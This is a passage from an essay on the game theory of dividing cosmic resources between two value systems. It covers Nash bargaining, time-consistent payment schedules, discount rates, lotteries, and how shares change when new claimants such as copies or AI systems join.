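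Equal amounts of energy may still achieve very unequal results. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature will be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle support a trillion times as much computation. If A values digital minds and waits for the cold, its half might support vastly more of them than B's half did. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, because it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures. Other researchers have questioned the benefit of waiting.

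B can gain this advantage too. If B cares as much about later lives as earlier ones, it should also wait, and the gap between them would disappear. If B prefers to use its energy early, it gets what it wanted. But an equal split of energy does not guarantee equal numbers of lives, and parties who care about the number of lives should settle this before they sign.

A late imbalance could also affect the parties' security. After 50 eras, A has more than 100 times as much energy as B, so B could seize A's stock only if attack took far less energy than defence. A could destroy B's small reserve with little loss to itself, so B would have to rely on defence being easier than attack or on A continuing to keep the agreement.

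All of this assumes that the dark energy driving the expansion stays constant. Measurements fit that assumption, but Ord notes they don't yet rule out the alternatives. If dark energy behaved differently enough, the number of galaxies within reach could be unlimited, and Ord thinks a civilisation might just be able to compute forever. The parties would then have no final total to split in half. Or the expansion of space could eventually tear apart even atoms. The parties would then have far less time, and a party that had saved its share for the cold future might lose it unused.

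### Civilisations outside the agreement

Alien civilisations might claim some of the territory before A or B reaches it. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, Olson (2014) compares the spread of such civilisations to the bubbles that form and grow during a phase transition, as when water boils. Each civilisation's territory grows until it meets the others. How much space this leaves for A and B depends on how often expanding civilisations arise, which nobody knows.

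Aliens could also change the division between A and B, because they might be closer on one side. If they stopped A at half the distance that B could travel in its own half of the sky, A would end up with an eighth as much territory as B, or a ninth of the total. The parties might not know about the aliens when they signed. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already be halfway to us before we could see it.

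A and B could protect themselves against this by dividing the sky into many narrow sectors and taking alternate ones, so that aliens on one side would reduce both shares by about the same amount. Losses to aliens during a delay would be harder to protect against. The 0.02% that A loses by waiting a million years includes only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach, and aliens might have settled others in the meantime.

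## Why the same bargaining rule gives a different division later

If A and B divide the stars between them and both keep the agreement, applying the same bargaining rule a thousand years later may still give a different division. The Nash solution depends on the parties' disagreement point and utility functions when they apply it, and both can change even if the resources don't. A rule is *time-consistent* if applying it again later, after the parties have followed their original agreement, confirms that agreement, and the Nash solution generally is not time-consistent.

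### A better fallback

Take two parties with linear values who divide one unit of resources. At first neither can secure anything alone, so each gets half. Later A could secure 0.4 without B, and B could secure 0.1 without A. Cooperation still yields one unit, which is 0.5 more than the two fallbacks combined. Between linear parties, the Nash solution gives each its fallback plus half of that gain. A now gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and B gets 0.35. In general, with fallbacks d_A and d_B,

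A's share = (1 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

A would not abandon the agreement over this, because the half it already has is worth more than its fallback of 0.4. But it has a good argument for renegotiating, since the rule both parties accepted would now give it a larger share. Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, calls an agreement *subgame individually rational* if each party always prefers it to no agreement, and time-consistent if renegotiating it later yields the original solution. The old half-and-half split is subgame individually rational but not time-consistent. If A's fallback had risen to 0.6, the split would be neither, because A would also do better with no agreement.

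B could refuse to renegotiate if the agreement bound A. Early work on games played over time assumed that agreements were binding. *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007), a tutorial, questions this assumption because rational players have no reason to keep a promise when they would do better by breaking it, and because courts hear many disputes between spouses, business partners and countries.

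### Richer parties bargain harder

Wealth can change the division even if the fallbacks stay equally good or bad. In the running example, A's values are linear and B's are satiable, and B gets a third. If B's values became linear too, B would get half.

The division can change even if B's values stay the same. Suppose B still values resources by their square root, but now owns some wealth that it would keep if the talks failed. With enough wealth, it values each further portion almost equally, so it bargains like a party that values resources linearly.

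| Wealth B owns outside the bargain | B's share of the unit under negotiation |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 0.1 units | 42% |
| 1 unit | 48% |
| 10 units | 49.7% |

A larger stock to divide doesn't have this effect by itself, because B would still have nothing without a deal.

Forethought considers people whose desires are partly satiable and partly linear. If they bargained today, they might get most of what they want just from the goods they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods but still want more of everything.

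For example, suppose a comfortable life would take a hundredth of the resources and is worth 10 to B, while all the rest would add only about 1. If B is poor when it bargains with A, whose utility is linear in resources, the Nash solution gives B that hundredth. B then has 91% of the highest utility it could get, and A has 99% of the resources. If they wait until B has secured a comfortable life by itself, they will split the resources equally. Waiting raises B's utility by only 5% but reduces A's share by almost half.

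A therefore wants to negotiate early and B wants to negotiate late. If B can demand a second negotiation after it becomes rich, A's 99% will not last.

### When the plan itself moves the fallbacks

The same bargaining rule can give a different division later even when everything goes as planned and no outside change gives the parties a reason to renegotiate. Economists call this a lack of dynamic consistency. They study it in *differential games*, in which the parties act continuously and their actions change some shared condition, such as a stock of capital or pollution, that affects what they can get later. Haurie (1976), in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*, pointed out that the Nash solution lacks dynamic consistency when the parties apply it directly to such a game. Petrosyan and Yeung, in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable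 Utility*, consider dynamic consistency crucial for keeping cooperation going.

Suppose A and B have one unit to divide in each of two eras. In the first era they develop probes together. A does the engineering and learns enough to manage fairly well alone. At the start neither has an advantage, so the rule gives each one unit out of the two. By the second era A could secure 0.4 alone and B only 0.1, so the rule gives A 0.65 of the remaining unit and B 0.35. A's position improved because both parties did what they had agreed to do. If they split the first era's unit equally and then renegotiate, A ends up with 1.15 units and B with 0.85.

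### Paying the weaker party in advance

B can protect itself by taking more in the first era. If B gets 0.65 and A gets 0.35 in that era, the rule can give A 0.65 in the second, and each party still ends up with one unit in total. When they apply the rule again at the start of the second era, it gives the division they had planned.

Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, gives the general method. Let ξᵢ(t) be what the rule, applied at date t, would give party i from then until the end. The party should receive payments at the rate

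βᵢ(t) = −dξᵢ(t)/dt.

At each moment, a party receives the amount by which its remaining entitlement falls. What the others still owe it then always equals what a new negotiation would give it, so it gains nothing by asking for one.

If a party's entitlement rises over time, the formula makes its payment negative, so it has to give resources to the others. Suppose the first era yields only 0.2 units and the second still yields one. The rule gives each party 0.6 over both eras, but it will give A 0.65 in the second era alone. A therefore has to hand over 0.05 in the first era, which it must already own or be able to borrow.

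Payments of this kind can be large. In one of Petrosyan's examples, four players act in turn. If all four cooperate, each receives 3 at the end, for a total of 12. But each could get 5 by breaking away on its turn, so without payments the first player would leave at once. The players divide the 12 by the *Shapley value*, which gives each player its average contribution to the groups it might join. The first player is entitled to 6.75. The other three pay it about 5.2 in the first stage, which reduces its remaining entitlement to about 1.6. In each of the next three stages, most or all of the money goes to the player whose turn it is. In the second and third stages it comes mainly from players still waiting for their turn, and in the fourth it comes from those whose turn has passed. With these payments, nobody gains by breaking away.

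The method assumes that utility is transferable, so one party can give up a unit of utility and another can receive exactly that unit. Parties whose utility is linear in resources satisfy this when they exchange resources. Everyone must also notice a breach quickly, because in Petrosyan's proof the other players respond by holding the offender to what it can secure alone.

Petrosyan and Yeung propose a payment schedule with the more modest aim of ensuring that nobody ever prefers to leave. It pays each party its gain from cooperation in equal instalments, plus whatever its fallback (the amount it could still earn alone) loses as time passes. Suppose A will earn 10 from ten years of cooperation and could have earned 6 alone. After five years A could still earn 5 alone, so it will leave unless the others still owe it at least 5. Under the schedule they owe it 7, which is the fallback of 5 plus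 half of the original gain of 4, so A collects only 3 in the first five years.

This schedule changes only when each party receives its resources, not the total it receives. But the amounts due on a given date may not equal what the parties produce then, so someone has to store or lend the difference. That would be difficult if the two value systems controlled separate galaxies. An advance to B also goes to whoever holds B's values early on, and they may use it up before the later holders, who get the smaller share, can save any of it.

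### When events leave the planned path

Both schedules assume that events follow the plan. Suppose the plan gives A 0.5 and assumes that A's fallback will be 0.4. If an unforeseen discovery raises the fallback to 0.6, A will want to leave, and neither schedule gives A anything extra to stay.

Kaitala and Pohjola (1990), in *Economic Development and Agreeable Redistribution in Capitalism*, studied a stronger requirement called *agreeability*. An agreement is agreeable if every party would rather continue it than stop cooperating, from any condition they could reach and not just those on the planned path. In their model, poor workers control how much income the state redistributes, and rich capitalists control how much capital the economy accumulates. Each side can hurt the other, workers by taxing capital heavily and capitalists by no longer investing. Each therefore cooperates, expecting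 that if it breaks the agreement, the other will stop cooperating too. *Efficient Game-Equilibrium Growth and Redistribution in a Capitalist Economy*, a working paper by the same economists, finds that in an efficient agreement everyone consumes little at first so that the economy grows as fast as possible, and income moves from the rich to the poor later.

A and B cannot foresee everything that will happen over the millions of years their division is meant to last, so agreeability is closer to what they need. It is also harder to achieve, because they would have to check every situation they might end up in.

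In some cases an agreement stays worth joining without any repair. *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games* (Marín-Solano, 2022) considers countries that negotiate over pollution, where each unit already in the air does a country the same harm whether or not that country signs. This harm cancels out when the country compares signing with not signing, so an agreement that is worth joining at one level of pollution is worth joining at every level. Hoof proves a similar result for both of his tests if the parties can choose only constant actions, such as a fixed yearly quota.

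A change gives A or B a new reason to renegotiate only if it affects what one of them gains from the deal. If both are linear and lose a tenth of their territory, and would have lost the same territory without an agreement, neither has a new reason to renegotiate. A's engineering skill reduced what A gained from the deal, because the skill was worth more to A alone than under the agreement.

### Changing the weights when payments are impossible

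Some things that parties care about cannot be transferred. If A wants wild ecosystems to survive and B wants them gone, a decision about a forest affects both, and A cannot transfer its satisfaction to B. The parties can then share the gains only through their joint decisions, so they have to adjust the Pareto weights instead of making payments.

*On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Yeung and Petrosyan) explains how to do this for games with chance events. (NTU stands for non-transferable utility.) The parties start with the last stage and choose weights that make its outcome fit the rule. They then do the same for the stage before, taking what will happen in the last stage as given, and so on back to the start. The rule could be the Nash solution, or it could require that every party's payoff exceed its fallback by the same proportion.

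*Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset* (Sorger, 2008) develops a version of Nash bargaining for parties who share an asset that produces more of itself, such as a fish stock. The parties apply the Nash rule recursively, so each bargain takes into account the bargains that will follow it. Nobody has to promise anything about the distant future, because everyone expects the later negotiations.

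Changing the weights usually makes the whole plan less efficient. Suppose there are two eras, and A and B each get utility equal to the square root of the resources they receive in each era. Neither discounts the second era, and they cannot store resources. With equal weights, each gets half in both eras. If the rule will give A 65% in the second era, B can take 65% in the first to compensate. They still do equally well overall, but each gets about 1% less utility than with equal halves, because the extra resources in one era add less utility than the smaller share in the other takes away. If the shares swing between 10% and 90%, each loses about 11% of their utility.

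Yeung and Petrosyan accept this loss because they think reaching an agreement matters more than full efficiency. They note that with constant weights there is often no plan that every party prefers, at every stage, to leaving. For A and B, the choice depends on how far the weights would have to move. A 1% loss is small in exchange for an agreement that survives renegotiation, but parties who expect large changes in the weights might give up a lot to prevent renegotiation instead.

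### Parties who discount the future differently

A difference in patience also changes the division when the rule is reapplied, even if neither side's fallback has changed. Under the earlier plan with constant and equal Pareto weights, A, the more patient side, was due to consume 99% of the resources in period 453. But if the two sides reapplied equal weights in that period, they would split its resources equally. Each recalculation makes the present the new starting date, which cancels the larger share that A had been waiting for.

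One response is for the group to plan each step knowing that it will recalculate later. Marín-Solano notes that the resulting plan is credible but generally inefficient, and that the parties' joint payoff can even be lower than without cooperation. He therefore compares two ways to set the weights by bargaining at every date, both of which work when the parties discount differently.

The two versions differ in what happens if the talks fail. In the *agreeable* version, the parties never cooperate again. Each party's weight is its bargaining power divided by its gain over this outcome, so a party that gains less from the deal gets more weight. In the running example, the gains are 0.67 for A and 0.58 for B, which gives the ratio of 0.87 to 1 found earlier. In the *time-consistent* version, the parties stop cooperating only for a moment and then negotiate again.

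Marín-Solano's pollution model shows how much this can matter. Suppose A and B are countries that profit from emissions and suffer equally from the pollution that builds up, 1% of which disappears each year. They are identical except that A discounts the future at 1% a year and B at 4%. His equations then give these results:

| Arrangement | A's emissions | B's emissions | Who does better than with no deal |
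|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Joint plan with equal weights | 1.4 | 1.4 | Only A |
| Bargaining, and failure ends cooperation for good | 0.6 | 3.4 | Both |
| Bargaining, and failure lasts only a moment | 0.8 | 3.1 | Both |

Equal weights would drive B away, even though they look fair, because B would have to cut its emissions by more than two thirds to prevent harm that it mostly discounts. In both bargained versions, A, the patient country, makes the deeper cuts. Patience weakens A's position because A has more to gain from a deal and B knows it. In Becker's model, by contrast, the patient household ended up with all the capital.

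The permanent threat also helps B more than the brief one does. When failure would last forever, the rule compares gains over the whole future. B discounts its future gains heavily, which makes them smaller, so the rule gives B more weight.

Both versions have a weakness. The agreeable one leaves nobody worse off than without cooperation, but it relies on a threat that the parties would have good reason to abandon, because both could gain by talking again after a breakdown. Over a million years, they would have many chances to do so. The time-consistent version needs no such threat, but Marín-Solano warns that it doesn't guarantee each party at least what it would get if they never cooperated, so a party that could leave for good might do so.

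### Spending on a fallback that nobody uses

Parties who expect to renegotiate will prepare for it. The formula for A's share gives A half a unit more in the final agreement for each extra unit of fallback, even if A never uses the fallback. A gains just as much by lowering B's fallback by a unit.

Suppose each party can raise its fallback from zero to d by using up d² units beforehand. A's best choice is d = 1/4, which uses 0.0625 units and, if B does nothing, adds 0.125 to A's share. B does the same for the same reason, so their fallbacks are equal again and they still divide the unit equally, but together they have wasted an eighth of a unit. If A alone held back, it would get 0.375, compared with the 0.4375 it keeps when both raise their fallbacks.

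The preliminary paper *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (Marimon and Rendahl, 2009) studies partnerships where a good outside offer can lead to new terms. The partners divert effort into unproductive activities that make them look more valuable to competitors. Two value systems that divide the cosmos may have no competitors to impress, but they could still build duplicate factories, hold back territory they would otherwise develop together, or keep useful discoveries to themselves.

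Renegotiation also discourages investments that would benefit both parties. Suppose A can spend 0.3 units now on a shared project that will add 0.5 units to what they later divide, without changing either fallback. A would get only half of the increase, or 0.25, so it will not fund the project alone, even though the two together would gain 0.2. B can solve this by contributing half of the 0.3 units in advance. That is easy for a single project with a known return, but difficult for research whose value nobody can estimate.

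Specialisation carries a similar risk. If A trades its stars for planets because planets suit its aims better, both parties gain at first, but A then depends on B for energy, so B can ask for more in the next negotiation. A may therefore prefer to keep some stars it has little use for, in which case the parties lose part of the gains from trade that made the agreement attractive.

The parties could agree to limit spending on fallbacks. But storing energy and learning to build its own probes also helps protect a party against accidents, so neither side could easily tell whether the other was being prudent or preparing to bargain.

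## Rules that give the same answer at every date, and what they cost

Haurie found that the Nash solution can give a different answer later even when everyone follows the plan, so the parties have a reason to spend resources preparing for the next negotiation. A rule that always gave the same answer would remove that reason. Economists have found two kinds of rule that come close to always giving the same answer. A *utilitarian* rule maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights. An *egalitarian* rule gives every party the same gain over its disagreement point, measured on fixed scales. Either kind can give almost everything to one party.

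### Agreeing before or after the facts come in

Suppose A and B both have linear values and will divide one unit of resources, but don't yet know who will be better at using it. In one of two equally likely states of the world, the whole unit would be worth 2 to A and 1 to B. In the other, it would be worth 1 to A and 2 to B.

If they wait until they know the state, the Nash solution gives each of them half. The more productive party gets a utility of 1 and the other gets 0.5, so each expects 0.75. If they bargain beforehand, the Nash solution gives the whole unit to whoever turns out to be more productive. Each then has an even chance of getting 2, so each expects 1.

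| Rule | Expected utility of each party if they agree beforehand | If they agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1 | 0.75 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 0.67 |

Only the utilitarian rule makes the date irrelevant here. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that no other kind of rule can do so in general. His theorem covers rules that choose from any set of available utilities that is convex and comprehensive. The set is convex if the parties can use lotteries, and comprehensive if any party could always accept less. The theorem also assumes that the rule is Pareto optimal and *linear*. A rule is linear if, when the parties might face either of two bargaining problems, the utilities it gives them in advance equal the probability-weighted average of what it would give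 them in each.

Every rule that meets both conditions is utilitarian. (Linearity here is a property of the rule, and the parties' values need not be linear.)

Myerson also considered a weaker condition, *concavity*, under which nobody does better by waiting for the uncertainty to end. He showed that only utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality, and Nash's condition that removing unchosen options must not change the choice.

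The Nash solution meets the other two conditions, so it must sometimes reward waiting. Suppose A and B might find a galaxy that they can divide, worth 1 to whoever gets all of it. Or, equally likely, they might find two resources, one worth 1 to A and nothing to B, and the other worth 0.1 to B and nothing to A. If they wait to see which they find before bargaining, A expects 0.75 and B expects 0.3. If they bargain beforehand, each expects 0.525, because B receives 95% of the galaxy to make up for A's larger gain in the other case. A would therefore rather wait, even though B would rather sign now.

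Under the egalitarian rule, neither A nor B would want to wait, but signing late could be very wasteful. If they found the pair of resources, B could gain only 0.1, so limiting A to the same gain would leave nine tenths of A's resource unused.

### Agreements reached in steps

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied parties who first agree on part of what is available and then use that agreement as their fallback when they bargain over everything. He required the final result to be the same whichever part they settle first, and used this condition to single out the rules that keep the parties' utility gains in a fixed ratio. The egalitarian rule is the case where the gains are equal. Proportional division differs from these rules because it fixes shares of the resources.

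Suppose the linear A and the satiable B of the running example divide half a unit first and the rest later. The Nash solution gives B a third of the first half. B can then fall back on that share, so it bargains harder over the rest and ends up with 39% of the whole, compared with 33% if they divide everything at once. Under the egalitarian rule, B gets 38% whether they bargain once or in stages.

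But to equalise gains, the parties have to agree on how to compare them. If they decided that each of B's gains counted for twice as much, B's share would fall from 38% to 17%, because B would need fewer resources to match A's gain. B therefore has a reason to understate how much it benefits. The Nash solution doesn't require the parties to compare their gains.

The egalitarian rule also responds badly to growth. A's share falls from 62% of one unit to about 10% of 100 units and 1% of 10,000, because B needs more and more resources to match each gain A makes. A utilitarian rule with equal weights shifts the shares towards A instead. If the stock grows enough, B gets almost everything under the egalitarian rule, and A does under the utilitarian one.

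Weakening the conditions adds few alternatives. Rachmilevitch, in *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021), combines a weaker version of Kalai's condition with several standard ones and is left with the same two candidates, the egalitarian rule and a utilitarian rule that leaves nobody below their disagreement point.

More rules are possible if the parties fix the order of issues in advance. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) models parties who take up issues one after another and treat each interim agreement as final for all the issues raised so far. The paper requires only that restarting from any interim agreement, with the same agenda, leads to the same later agreements. Kalai also requires the result to be the same whatever the agenda.

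The rule that O'Neill and colleagues derive is the limit of applying the Nash solution in smaller and smaller steps. Over a tiny step, any smooth utility function is almost a straight line, so the difference between satiable and linear values disappears. If A and B each start with a little and a shared stock then grows, the rule gives each of them half of every new unit, however large the stock becomes.

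This is the most promising of the rules for parties who want a lasting mixture. It gives A less than a single Nash bargain over the whole stock, which would have given A two thirds. Because it divides only the resources already available, it also can't let the parties trade claims on resources in one possible future for claims in another. In the example with uncertain productivity, that trade raised both parties' expected utility from 0.75 to 1.

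### A 1% change under fixed weights

Utilitarian rules can fail to pick a division when both parties have linear values. If the parties' utilities equal their shares, x and 1 − x, and the weights are equal, the weighted sum is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x, so every split maximises it. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that, for two parties, the rules that meet Myerson's conditions are the utilitarian ones with an "egalitarian tie-breaking". When both parties are linear, this tie-break may decide the whole division.

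Suppose a better design lets A achieve the same aims with 1% fewer resources, so that each unit of resources does about 1.01 times as much for A. The sum becomes 1.01x + (1 − x), which is largest at x = 1, so A gets everything. If B then found a design that needed 2% fewer resources, everything not yet used would go to B.

Logarithmic utility removes this sensitivity. A's utility becomes log(1.01x), which equals log x + log 1.01, and the added constant doesn't affect which x is best. The shares stay in the ratio of the weights, however much each party can achieve with a unit of resources. For other utility functions, the effect depends on how quickly utility levels off. In the following table, both parties have the same type of utility function, the weights are equal, and only A's aims come to require fewer resources.

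| Utility from an amount c | A's share if each unit does 1% more for A | If each unit does ten times as much for A |
|---|---|---|
| c (linear) | 100% | 100% |
| c^0.9 (almost linear) | 52% | Practically 100% |
| √c | 50.2% | 91% |
| log c | 50% | 50% |
| −1/c (levels off faster) | 49.9% | 24% |

In the last row, A loses resources by becoming more efficient, because it now needs less to be nearly satisfied. A might therefore hide its discovery.

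One possible repair is to rescale each party's utilities. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, supports the *relative utilitarian* rule, which sets each party's disagreement point to 0 and its best available outcome to 1, then maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities. If A's costs fall by 1%, its best outcome improves by the same proportion, and the rescaling cancels the change. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* derives this rule from Nash's conditions by replacing the condition about removed options with a weak form of linearity.

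But the date then matters again. Before A and B know who will be more productive, each could expect at most 1.5, from owning everything in both states. If they set the scales at that point, the unit goes to the more productive party. If they reset the scales after learning the state, owning everything counts as 1 for each of them and every split ties. Keeping the original scales leaves them exposed to small changes in cost, while resetting the scales removes the guarantee that a later calculation will confirm the earlier one.

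Parties with linear utilities could avoid both problems by agreeing to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their resources. But this rule always gives each party half, so it is equivalent to a fixed split and has the same lower expected utility of 0.75.

### When one party receives everything

The agreement that gives A and B an expected utility of 1 leaves one of them with nothing in each state. Unlike the bet between Alice and Bob, it doesn't require different beliefs, because A and B both consider the states equally likely. They agree to an endpoint because each has the same chance of winning and resources do twice as much for the winner.

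Once A and B learn the state, the loser would gain 0.5 from a new Nash bargain. If both expect the loser to get a new bargain, the early agreement is worth only 0.75 to each, the same as waiting. The winner cannot appeal to a shared interest in efficiency, because with linear values every division of the unit is now Pareto optimal. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between respecting unanimous preferences before uncertainty ends and respecting them afterwards. A and B both preferred the early agreement to an even split before they learned the state, but they no longer both do.

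Lawsuits show the same pattern on a small scale. Yıldız notes in *Bargaining over risky assets* that people often negotiate a settlement while a court is still deciding parts of the case. Each ruling removes some uncertainty about the final payment, and one side may then reject a settlement that both would have signed earlier.

A and B can keep most of the gain without choosing an endpoint. If they guarantee the less productive party a fraction f of the unit, each has an expected utility of 1 − f/2. A 10% guarantee reduces this from 1 to 0.95, and a 20% guarantee reduces it to 0.9. If the less productive party could secure a tenth of the resources by breaking away, the 10% guarantee would remove the incentive to do so.

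Some economists reject judging an agreement only by what people expected from it. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (2004) proves that several plausible assumptions about welfare rule out evaluations made purely before the uncertainty ends. This argument concerns fairness rather than stability, but a guaranteed minimum serves both.

Satiable parties rarely agree to such extreme outcomes. If A and B both valued the square root of what they produced, equal weights would give the more productive party two thirds of the resources in each state. With logarithmic utility, each party would get half in both states.

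### Bargaining before the size of the universe is known

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and the long-term future, describes a deal that depends on how much computation the universe can support. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about later lives almost as much as present ones. Eve cares about herself and prefers to benefit soon. Both think the universe is equally likely to be vast, able to support practically unlimited computation, or much smaller. They agree that if it is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, a million dollars. If it is vast, Eve will give Tom 100,000 dollars.

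The terms look bad for Tom, but a dollar may help bring about far more good lives in the vast universe. If it does more than ten times as much good there, he gains on average. Eve gains too, because to her a dollar is worth the same in either universe. If they then learn that the universe is small, Tom has nothing left.

Wei Dai applied the idea to a person who is unsure which moral view is correct. The person imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. Delegates who care most about the size of the future would trade their votes in a small universe for votes in a vast one. Someone who now believes the universe is small might conclude that these delegates have no votes left, even though nobody made the trade. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai restates the argument and accepts that a total utilitarian may reject it.

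There is good reason to reject it, because the contract is imaginary. It gives Tom no real claim on Eve's money in the vast universe, as a signed contract would have, and people could imagine other contracts that required the opposite payment. Value holders who sign an agreement before they know how much there is to divide can't reject it for this reason, since each of them received something for what it gave up. How much there is to divide is still uncertain, because it depends on how dark energy behaves.

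Suppose the linear A and the satiable B think the stock is equally likely to be 1 unit or 100 units. If they waited to learn its size before bargaining, the Nash solution would give B a third of the stock in either case. If they bargain now, it gives B all of the small stock and about 30% of the large one. Bargaining now raises A's expected utility by about 4% and B's by about 2%, compared with waiting.

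So A accepts an even chance of disappearing in return for a gain of 4%. A holder whose utility is truly linear in resources should accept these terms. But reserving a tenth of the small stock for A would lower A's expected utility by only about 0.2% and B's by 0.5%. If anyone doubts that the losing side would keep the agreement, the reserve seems worth these small losses as insurance.

### When a lottery is better than a split

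Linear holders are indifferent between a split and a lottery at matching odds, so anything that makes the whole worth more than twice as much as a half will make them prefer the lottery. Suppose each holder must spend a tenth of the total stock on fixed costs before it can do anything useful. If A and B split the stock equally, each has 0.4 of it left. If they draw lots at even odds, the winner has 0.9 left, so each expects 0.45 and should prefer to draw lots.

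If both valued resources at their square root, they would refuse the lottery, because the split would be worth 0.63 to each and the lottery only 0.47. Someone who values a comfortable life at 10 and everything beyond it at 1, as in the earlier example, should also refuse. To that person, half of everything is worth about 10.5, while an even chance of everything is worth 5.5.

Even linear parties should first look for a less drastic way to save the fixed costs than a single lottery over everything. If the costs are for research, the parties can do it once and share the results. If each galaxy needs its own expensive headquarters, they can take alternate galaxies instead of dividing each one. The lottery makes sense only for something they can neither share nor divide, such as a law that has to apply everywhere.

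Peitler doubts that a rational group could prefer a lottery to both of its possible results. He imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash solution, the arbitrator must flip a coin rather than give the item directly to either person. But for an arbitrator who maximises expected utility, a coin flip is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it can't be better than both. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

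He suggests that people like the coin flip for other reasons. They may enjoy being treated alike, need a way to break a tie, or distrust the arbitrator. The enjoyment doesn't matter to value holders who care only about what finally happens to the resources. The other two reasons apply strongly to them, because ties are common between linear parties and neither party will trust an arbitrator chosen by its rival. A and B also need only an agreement that both will sign, which doesn't require them to behave like one rational person. B would not sign an agreement that gave everything to A.

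The loser must also be unable to reopen the result. A party that has lost a winner-take-all draw risks nothing by resisting, whereas a split gives both parties something to protect. The parties would need to carry out the result of a draw almost as soon as they knew it, or hand the task to machinery that neither could stop.

### One decision, several discount rates

Parties who consume their own shares can each use their own discount rate, but they need a common rate for decisions that affect everybody, such as how fast to develop a risky technology or how long to preserve a region that both care about. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied such decisions in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), where everyone consumes the same stream of goods over time. They proved that if people's discount rates differ at all, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities without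 making one person a dictator must be time-inconsistent. In the earlier *Collective Time Preferences*, they note that this is true even if everyone values consumption at any single moment in the same way.

Suppose A's discount factor is 0.99 per period, B's is 0.98, and the two give their discounted utilities equal weight whenever they make a decision. They consider a project that would take 1 unit of utility from each of them in period 100 and give each 1.014 units in period 101. At the start, they discount the gain relative to the loss by a factor of about 0.987, which is closer to A's factor because B gives period 100 much less weight than A does. The gain is therefore worth slightly more than the loss, and they approve the project. In period 100, they weight their utilities equally again, so the factor is 0.985. The gain is now worth slightly less than the loss, and they cancel the project.

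Jackson and Yariv (2011) found this pattern in people as well. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the subjects who acted as social planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up everyone's utility.

The economist Stéphane Zuber studied the same difficulty in *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?* (2011). He found that a group that respects unanimous preferences can make consistent plans without taking its history into account only if each person's utility is a sum over periods and the group maximises a weighted sum of those utilities. For the group's ranking of two options to stay the same when both are postponed by the same amount of time, everyone must also have the same constant discount rate.

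Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be time consistent if its preferences may depend on the date. A and B can carry forward the weights they started with instead of making them equal again. In period 100, A's utility then counts 2.8 times as much as B's, and they go ahead with the project as planned. Millner and Heal add that individual choices can't show whether a group should be consistent or apply the same preferences at every date, because a person with a constant discount rate does both.

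If A and B carry the weights forward, B's utility will count for about one part in 26,000 in their joint decisions by period 1,000, much as the impatient household in Becker's model ends up with no capital. If they reset the weights to equal in each period, B keeps its influence, but they will sometimes abandon plans they have already spent resources on.

*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) offers another solution for choices about benefits that arrive at an uncertain date. A group can respect unanimity, avoid having a dictator, and judge options the same way however far it postpones them, if it gives up the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, a group that prefers one option to another must still prefer it when the same chance of some third outcome is added to both. A group that violates the axiom can make a plan before a chance event and prefer a different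 one afterwards, so its members could again have a reason to reopen the agreement.

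## New value holders, copies and converts

So far we have assumed that the parties stay the same. Over millions of years, new claimants will appear, including children with values of their own, new AI systems, and copies of existing minds. If their claims are as good as those of the original parties, the shares have to change, even if the bargaining rule and the stock of resources stay the same.

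### What a newcomer costs the others

If A and B have half each and C joins as an equal, each of the three gets a third, so A and B both lose a third of what they had. If 98 newcomers join as equals instead, A keeps 1% of the total.

Under the Nash solution, how much the existing value holders lose to a newcomer depends on the newcomer's values. In the running example, A has linear values and two thirds of the resources, while B has satiable values and one third. If a newcomer, C, also has linear values, the shares become 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. If C's values are satiable like B's, A gets 50% and B and C get 25% each. C gets more with linear values because it concedes less readily.

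A and B lose the same proportion in each case. A rule is *population monotonic* if no original party gains when a newcomer joins and the resources stay the same. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (Thomson and Lensberg, 1989) describes this as a form of solidarity, since everyone should help to meet a claim that everyone accepts. The condition doesn't limit how much a party can lose.

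Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, proved that only one rule has this property and meets four standard conditions: the result is efficient, it does not depend on the parties' names, it does not depend on the units of their utility scales, and it changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. The rule, the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, gives every party the same fraction of the most utility it could get. In the running example, A receives 62% of the resources and B receives 38%, which gives each 62% of the utility of owning everything. When C arrives, with utility linear in resources, that fraction falls to 41% for all three. A and C then hold 41% of the resources each, and B holds 17%.

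### When one side profits from an arrival

The Nash solution is not always population monotonic. A small three-party problem in Thomson (2020), *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, is a counterexample, although the paper uses it to make a different point.

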